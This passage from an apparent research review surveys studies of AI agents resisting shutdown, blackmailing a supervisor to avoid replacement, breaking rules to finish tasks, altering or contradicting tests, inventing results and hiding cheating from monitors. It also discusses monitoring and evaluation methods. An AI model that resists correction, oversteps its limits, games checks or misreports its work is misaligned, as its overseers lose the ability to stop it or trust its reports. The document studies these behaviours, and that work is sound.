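A commenter named Paul objected on the page that sensible developers wouldn't build a system that maximises an explicit goal and then patch it with penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky replied that other designs, including agents meant to act only in ways their overseers approve of, would probably also end up searching for a maximum over a rich set of options. Developers of current language models do not write lists of penalties as the story describes, but they do train models against observed misconduct, and they have to find out whether a model learns to avoid only the examples or everything its overseers would object to. Arbital recommends that a system choose from a set of approved strategies instead of from everything its designers have not yet forbidden.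 This stops the system from exploiting omissions in the list of prohibitions, but it also rules out useful solutions that nobody thought to approve.

### Whether training produces planners of this kind

The theory so far assumes an agent that compares outcomes and picks the best. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, later disputed a common reason for expecting training to produce such an agent. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward. Turner calls such an agent a reward optimiser, meaning that it would reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

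He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network was probably processing information about trash and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to find trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it still has no reason to press the button, because training never strengthened any thought about it. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that the robot will seek reward either. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

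Turner concluded that any reasoning that assumes agents optimise reward is suspect until something else supports it. This makes his own theorem less relevant in practice, because it concerns policies that are optimal for a reward function. He and his colleagues had expected its main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, partly because the field aims to bring those closer to optimal. But if reward only shapes habits of thought, we can't predict those habits from a theorem about what maximises reward.

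The essay covers a family of training methods called model-free policy gradients, and Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model already has concepts of graders and scores, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. The versions of o3 that followed their grader's supposed preferences show that at least some score-seeking can emerge, but not that reward was the model's main aim. Much reward hacking, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program, requires no interest in reward.

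The argument also doesn't address an agent that is driven by outcomes. Turner uses instrumental convergence to explain why the robot wouldn't press the button, since pressing it would make the robot stop putting trash away. In a footnote he quotes Pope, who suggests that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse, and calls this convergent power-seeking. So Turner, one of the main critics of the adversarial picture, accepts that an agent with an ordinary goal could have a reason to take control of its own training.

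A trained system may also follow the pattern in the table without calculating anything. If forbidden routes often earned reward in training, the system could acquire a habit of trying them whenever the permitted route fails. This habit might not extend to an unfamiliar kind of obstacle, whereas a planner would work out a new route.

### Why uncertainty can make an agent accept a stop

The chess robot resists shutdown because it treats its goal as certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

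Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational person who knows the action's value will allow it only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot useful information about its own goal, so the robot has no reason to block that decision.

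Waiting is worth less if the person can make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e, which exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. A confident robot therefore tolerates very little human error, and one that is completely certain will wait only for a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But an agent that wrongly believes it understands its task better than its overseers do would reason the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates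 a preference to the robot. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Developers cannot solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with too little idea of what people want makes poor proposals, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can get information only from the person's decision. If it could learn what it needs elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

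The result depends most on the robot's aim of doing what is best for the person. An outcome-driven agent that is unsure whether its user would mind a breach has a reason to ask first, or to treat a blocked connection as a sign that somebody wants it offline. A score-seeker has no such reason, because the user's wishes matter to it only as far as they affect its score. Any uncertainty it has will be about what the grader rewards, and it may learn nothing about that from a person reaching for the off switch.

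## Experiments that set a task against a rule or a shutdown

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, put language models in a position similar to that of Omohundro's chess robot. The models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems, for instance by overwriting the script.

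Palisade later extended the study to thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a job to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the figure only to 67%. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

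Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. The two Google DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command that would shut it down. A run therefore failed if the model first tried to save its answers, even if it sabotaged nothing.

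| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Prompt warns of a possible shutdown and says to allow it | 84% |
| Prompt says that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown order comes after the answers are in | 100% |

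When the prompt clearly gave shutdown precedence, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well, even in DeepMind's environment, so compliance depends heavily on the exact wording.

The version with the late shutdown order is the most useful here because a model that valued its own survival would have had the same reason to resist before and after handing in its answers. A model with only an instrumental reason to resist would lose it once the work was done, and all three models behaved this way. In the runs where Gemini had been told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, its reasoning included statements that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress.

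Some of this resistance may have come from misreading the task rather than from defiance. In 89% of those same runs, Gemini also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers compared the model to an escape room player who is told that picking up the key will end the game early and assumes that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

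Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what the result means for safety. One of the researchers distinguished a narrow reason to resist shutdown, that it would stop the current task, from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might instil. The narrow reason was enough to explain everything in the experiment. A critic replied that it is also enough to cause the danger, because a system could work out in each new task that being switched off would interfere. The researcher answered that developers can remove a reason that comes from instructions by writing better instructions, such as a standing order that shutdown always comes first. Others doubted that a general order would work unless it named the specific behaviour. If they are right, developers would again have to block strategies one at a time.

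In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on seven models released that year. They took recordings of agents doing software work, cut each one off partway, and inserted a shutdown request for the tested model to answer. The model could use a tool to check that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, models refused, postponed the shutdown or carried on working in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7%. Resistance on the scale that Palisade found therefore seems to depend on Palisade's unusual set-up or on older models.

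A low rate of resistance isn't always good, since an agent should not obey a stranger. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 never resisted when it had the checking tool, but resisted in 23% of tests without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted genuine requests to stop, but it also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files.

Doubt about the sender can't explain all the remaining resistance. In the developer sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a request during a benchmark task, then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Across the three sets, between 12% and 26% of non-compliant responses prioritized the task. Models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is consistent with an instrumental reason for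 resisting, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, but the messages also differed in other ways.

### Performance targets against rules

In ordinary jobs, an agent is more likely to face a rule against the one method that would reach its target than a shutdown. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial had to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified, because the other 25 had a laboratory result just above the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 treated these results, without evidence, as possible data entry errors and overwrote all 25 with lower values.

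Each scenario has two versions. The "mandated" version orders the agent to reach the target, for example by saying that the analysis must show statistical significance. The "incentivized" version only mentions what depends on the target, such as a good chance that a journal will accept the paper. Four AI models judged each run, and Li and colleagues counted it as misaligned if the median judgement was that the agent had intentionally broken a constraint.

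The benchmark first appeared in December 2025 and now covers models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs in 80. The share of misaligned runs was 21% for GPT-5.5, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for Grok 4.20, and between 25% and 44% for most of the other eight models. Agents broke a constraint only slightly more often under a direct order than under softer wording. In 473 pairs of runs, they did so 159 times under the order and 139 times under the softer wording, including 109 pairs in which they did so under both. When Li and colleagues ran older models from nine product families on the same scenarios, the newer model did better in five families and worse in four.

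When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own misaligned runs, it called them unethical in 61% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Ignorance of the ethics therefore can't explain most of the violations. But the models may not have recognised the violations at the time, because they had been asked to reach a target rather than to look for misconduct.

Every scenario in the benchmark includes a target that the agent can't honestly reach, so there is no comparison with the same work when the target is easy or absent. This gap matters for premise 2. Misbehavior rates also depend heavily on the story around the task. Two scenarios involved nearly the same analysis of experimental data, but models misbehaved in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in under 5% when preparing a grant renewal.

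### Blackmail with and without a conflicting goal

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model read a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The study varied two pressures on the model: a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, and the threat that another system would replace it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that models acted against the company when they faced either pressure. A goal conflict is the kind of obstacle described in premise 2, since the company's new plans would prevent the model from pursuing its assigned goal.

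The threat of replacement is harder to interpret. In one condition, Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same aims. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company. Others distrusted what the emails said about the new system, and a few asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. The models had no task to interrupt, so this condition provides little evidence about premise 2. The behaviour might be evidence that models value their own survival, which would be more worrying, or the models might have been playing out a familiar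 story.

More recent results are mixed. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 35 scenarios and found average rates of misaligned behaviour of 33% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36% for Grok 4.20, with lower rates for GPT models. When the researchers removed both the threat to the model and the opportunity to misbehave, the rates fell close to zero. But GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano sometimes misbehaved at least as much when they had an opportunity but faced no threat as when both were present, which is hard to explain as an attempt to remove an obstacle.

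Anthropic has since changed its safety training, and its *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The scenario had become famous by then, so a perfect score on it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar conflict. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted with fraud as agents in other experimental scenarios.

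### What the methodological critique weakens

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that research on scheming repeats the mistakes scientists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who trained a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed his recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. The researchers see similar problems in studies of AI: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations.

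They object that the blackmail study's scenario closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic's supplementary materials acknowledge. A model that blackmails someone in such a story shows that it can write a blackmailer's part. This seriously weakens *Agentic Misalignment* as evidence of how models behave in ordinary work, most of all in the replacement condition, where the model's motive is in question.

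They object that the models in the shutdown study had contradictory instructions. If someone told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, nobody would consider it dangerous for the model to waver between them. On this view, Palisade found the same wavering in a more frightening scenario. The comparison does undermine the idea that o3 wanted to survive, as do DeepMind's results. It is a weaker objection to premise 2, because if an agent wavers between finishing its work and stopping when told, its overseers can't rely on being able to stop it, whatever its reasons.

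The critique applies to only part of the constraint-violation benchmark. Ordering a model to make an analysis show significance comes close to ordering it to falsify the analysis, so some failures in the mandated version may be obedience. Obedience explains failures in the incentivized version much less well, and Grok 4.20 still broke constraints in 56% of those runs. But Summerfield and colleagues' call for control conditions applies to both versions. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to meeting it.

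### Changing only the obstacle

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks with no dramatic story. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. For instance, an agent that had to submit a computing job before a deadline could request priority or use a more privileged account that wasn't assigned to it. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, such as whether anyone was watching, how clearly the rule was stated, or whether the official procedure worked.

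Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), counting versions in which the rules permitted it. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 of the 210 runs in that version. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents mostly followed the rules when they had a permitted way to finish, but some broke them when they had none, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of permitted and forbidden routes.

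This still leaves open whether the agents had noticed the rule and understood that it applied. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 12 open models and 97 scenarios in simulated organisations. In each scenario, the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule that the user had no authority to lift. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another it appeared only in an internal document that the task referred to. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to persist. To apply pressure, they instructed the agent in the prompt not to leave the task unfinished, and used software that sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

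| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to persist | Violations with pressure to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning, so it had neither missed the rule nor forgotten it. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

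In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to release a research grant payment that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person. When the tool rejected this, the model stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second reminder, it considered an exception procedure, noted that this was meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, and used it anyway. When the user had stated the two-signature rule, the model followed it through six reminders.

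The instructions to continue seem to have caused the extra violations. When the software told the agent that the message did not come from the user but did not tell it to keep going, nearly all models showed no significant rise in violations. Half of the extra violations came before any reminder, when the agent had only the opening instruction to finish.

### How far premise 2 holds

*Unfinished-Bench* supports premise 2 most directly, because it shows agents reading a rule, recognising that it stands in the way of the task and breaking it to finish. The shutdown studies also show that resistance can disappear once no work remains. Neither the rule-breaking nor the resistance requires a survival instinct or hostility towards overseers.

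The experiments support little more than the claim that AI systems sometimes act against their overseers while pursuing the goals they were given. Lee and colleagues designed their tasks so that nobody could approve an exception and the agent had no way to ask. In a real office, an agent could often send a message and wait, and nobody has measured how often real tasks rule that out. Results also varied widely between models. When the rule was in a document and the agent faced pressure to persist, gpt-oss-120b broke it in 90% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1%. GLM 5.3's low rate and Claude Opus 4.7's lack of violations in the constraint-violation benchmark suggest that training can produce capable agents that usually leave a task unfinished when the rules require it.

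The difference between rules given by the user and rules found in a document may matter most for oversight. Agents usually obeyed the person who gave them the task, even when that meant failing at it. But many of the limits on an agent at work come from people outside the conversation, such as a security team, a finance department or a customer who has withdrawn consent. Their rules reach the agent through documents and tools, and these models were most likely to override rules that came that way.

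## Specification gaming from simulated robots to language-model agents

Agents could finish the office tasks only by breaking a written rule, but an agent can game a specification without breaking one. Researchers were collecting cases of specification gaming long before language models could do useful work.

### Gaming without any grasp of the intention

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent with reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the developers had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It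 scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected such cases. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, in which designers reward an agent for steps on the way to a goal as well as for reaching it. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they are given for changes in some measure of progress, such as distance to the finish. Moving forward then earns points, moving back loses them and, if we ignore discounting, a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points from the same targets on every lap of the lagoon.

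In another of DeepMind's examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of many candidate solutions, had to land a simulated aircraft. The algorithm got a perfect score by producing a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero.

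In each case, a search tried many behaviours and kept the ones that scored well. The designers' wishes affected the search only through the score, so the search could find a flaw in the specification without any understanding of the designers. We also have no reason to think the boat agent knew what a race was. It got a high score without being a score-seeker in the sense used earlier, since it needed no concept of a grader.

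### What changes when a system can recognise the intention

Language models can often tell what the author of a task wanted because they have learned from human writing. When a model exploits a gap in the task's specification, we can therefore ask whether it knew that people would object and whether it hid what it had done. The word "cheating" tends to blur these two questions with whether the model exploited the gap at all, but each of the three needs its own evidence.

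Researchers can show that a model exploited a gap in the task specification from the result alone, if the result could not have come about any other way. To show that the model knew the exploit was unwanted, they need further evidence, such as an explicit instruction it disregarded or reasoning in which it recognised the problem. To show that it hid the exploit, they need evidence that it acted to keep others from finding out. Failing to mention a shortcut is weaker evidence of hiding, because models leave many things out of their reports.

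### Tests that no honest solution can pass

We can't learn much about specification gaming from a passing score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Such a result could come from gaming the tests or from ordinary poor work.

Zhong and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task. They used a language model to alter tests from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). In one version of each task, they changed a single expected result, so a test might require 5 where the written task implied 4. In the other, they kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so the same function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same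 input. For the software repairs, they discarded any altered test that passed with either the original correct repair or no repair at all. This left 349 repair tasks and 103 puzzles in each version.

A program that follows the written task cannot pass the tests, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats. The agent's instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a wrong test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the repair tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed result.

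A model might have taken a single changed result as the better guide to what the user wanted, since programmers often use tests to record how their software should behave. That explanation is less plausible for the contradictory tests, because no ordinary, consistent program can pass them. To pass, an agent has to do something peculiar or change the tests. The Claude models mostly changed the tests, despite the explicit instruction not to.

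The wording of the prompt strongly affected results on the puzzles. GPT-5 passed 92% of the contradictory puzzles when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but 1% when told to stop if it found a flawed test. With the same change, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Much of GPT-5's apparent cheating on the puzzles was therefore a response to an unclear or contradictory request. On the repair tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Something other than an unclear request must explain most of that behaviour, although an agent working through a large project may also lose track of its instructions.

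Agents cheated more often on tasks that had been easy in their original form. The altered tasks were all impossible by permitted means, so the easier ones offered no better chance of succeeding honestly. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hard repair takes longer to understand, even for an agent that only wants a shortcut. In terms of the earlier comparison of routes, q was zero for every task and b was higher for the easier ones.

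Agents also had to keep submitting answers after each failure. When the researchers let them end the task by asking a person to step in, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Most of the two OpenAI models' cheating in this experiment therefore depended on their having no way to stop. This fits the finding in *Instrumental Choices* that agents mostly took shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked.

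### Gaming outside programming

Most research on language models that game specifications has used programming tasks, where tests are easy to write and sometimes easy to get around. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales agent has too few valid sales to meet its quota on the last day of the quarter. Its emails also contain some invalid sales, such as one that belongs to a colleague, and the researchers count the run as gaming if the agent reaches the quota.

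Two other settings compare an agent's behaviour under different conditions. In one, a customer service agent has to end each conversation by sending a link for rating its performance. The researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link with rude customers than with friendly ones. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message recommends replacing either the email assistant itself or a different assistant that works in Slack. If the model hides the message more often when it is the one to be replaced, general carelessness with emails can't explain the difference. Summerfield and colleagues asked for this kind of control condition.

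Every model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. One of the settings with the highest average rates is weaker evidence than some others. In that setting, a prompt tells the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Choosing that answer counts as gaming, but a model might reasonably take the statement as a hint about what the user wants.

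### Whether the model knew that people would object

In February 2025 Palisade Research published a study in which language models were asked to win against a strong chess program, and some of them tampered with the game instead of trying to win by playing. Critics objected that the models had not been told to play fairly. Someone who asks for a win at chess normally means a win by legal moves, and a language model should know this. But the models could also run commands on the computer hosting the game, so they might have taken the task to be a hacking puzzle.

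One way to test the objection is to change the prompt. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* did this in versions of Palisade's chess and shutdown studies and of a METR task, with prompts ranging from an order to win at all costs to an order not to cheat. Overall, o3 gamed the tasks by far the most, often even when told not to cheat, which an unclear prompt can't explain. But the results also changed with the wording, and the study relied on a single Claude model to judge what counted as gaming.

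*Winning at All Cost* (2025) tested models at tic-tac-toe against an opponent designed to play perfectly, so they could not win honestly. When the prompt was about not losing, models frequently left the game rather than make a move that might lose it. Leaving satisfies the literal instruction and harms nobody, and a system that simply follows instructions literally might do the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the chess and tic-tac-toe studies as tests of single toy settings, and we can't infer much from either game about how often models cheat in real work.

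METR's evidence comes from more realistic tasks. In June 2025 it reported on reward hacking in its evaluations, including RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering on AI systems. In one task, an agent had to speed up a script for further training a model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an outside attempt to repeat the result on that task. According to its summary of METR's finding, some models, especially o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work.

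METR found and catalogued such cases with simple methods for monitoring chains of thought. It concluded that the models knew their cheating was not what users intended and did it anyway, and for that reason it attributed the behaviour to misalignment. This conclusion goes further than Zhong and colleagues' result, because passing an impossible test doesn't establish what the model understood. If METR is right, the behaviour is also very different from the boat's, and telling these models more about what users wanted might not have helped, since they already knew.

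In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less consistent signs of such knowledge. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looked at tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters while staying within a defined scope and a set of rules. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside the scope or broke the rules, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone. None of the prompts encouraged cheating.

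AISI used an automated monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. It had improved the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and had checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

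When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood what was allowed. That is plausible for tasks that allow some hacking but not all of it. The line between the two is probably easier to misread than the intended goal of METR's engineering tasks.

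The models' reasoning didn't settle the question either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for the action in 87% of its cases, because it decides when to write any. But AISI found runs in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, with the model's own doubt blocking the first action.

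One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error, much like the spreadsheet task that OpenAI set by accident. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

### Whether the model hid what it did

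AISI's interviews show that overseers can't rely on asking a model whether an action was permitted. The answers alone don't establish concealment, because a model that calls a forbidden action permitted may be lying or may have misunderstood the rules.

Zhong and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used Claude models to look for cheating in records of the agents' work. The monitors caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software repairs. In one case a monitor missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to make a program stop relying on outdated settings, but an altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. The model did what the test required and wrote that this preserved compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted that explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up the justification on purpose or had misunderstood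 the task.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a model has to answer a set of questions stored in separate files, one of which is empty. An automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format. A run counts as gaming if the model submits an answer that passes and doesn't mention that the question is missing. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise wasn't there, read the code that would score its answer, and invented a summary. Anyone who read the summary would reasonably believe that the article existed, but the model took no further step to stop them from finding out that it didn't.

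The strongest evidence that agents hide what they do comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of 2026, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR rated incidents on "overreach", meaning how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended, and "deceptiveness", meaning what it had done to avoid detection or conceal evidence. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that agents with hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them or appear to finish them. METR knew of no egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

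*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, puts the number of incidents at 44 and reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a question, then deliberately widened the uncertainty range on its own answer so that the result wouldn't look implausible. This concealment is also evidence that the agent expected someone to be suspicious, since it would otherwise have had no reason to disguise its accuracy.

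A fake screenshot, like invented sales figures, is no use to an outcome-driven agent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers an explanation that fits score-seeking better, that developers in effect train agents to convince them a problem is solved. METR drew its incidents from published safety reports, private reports by companies and its own tests, so they show that concealment happens but don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. It is a separate question whether agents that hide things from a grader will also hide them from people who rely on their work.

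The table lists what each body of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Exploited a gap or broke a limit | Knew that this was unwanted | Hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners (OpenAI) | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Evaluations of 2025 (METR) | Yes | Yes, in METR's judgement | Not established |
| Impossible coding tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | Yes, by design | Likely in many cases, given the explicit instructions | Unclear |
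| Chess and related tasks (*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*) | Yes | Likely for o3 when told not to cheat | Not established |
| Eight varied settings (Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues) | Yes | In some individual runs | Invented answers without saying so |
| Hacking tests (AISI) | Yes | In some runs | Not established |
| Incidents of 2026 (METR) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some incidents |

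### How much cheating can distort a measurement

METR planned to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. Its estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted those runs.

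| How METR counts cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR judged from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI shared that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems.

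These figures show how much cheating can affect a measurement, not how often models cheat. A few runs on long tasks can greatly change a time horizon, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

METR also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour. Its evidence included incidents inside OpenAI, in some of which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on private information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

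METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. It would be more concerned about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to evade detection. An outside evaluator who tests a model only before its release cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

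## Whether gaming can be trained away or grows with capability

The optimist's case about gaming starts from the fact that developers can correct misbehaviour they can see. On this view, they can notice a cheat and close the gap that allowed it, much as Decker's engineers patch small problems in aircraft. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Clear instructions also help. Stricter wording nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on Zhong and colleagues' puzzles.

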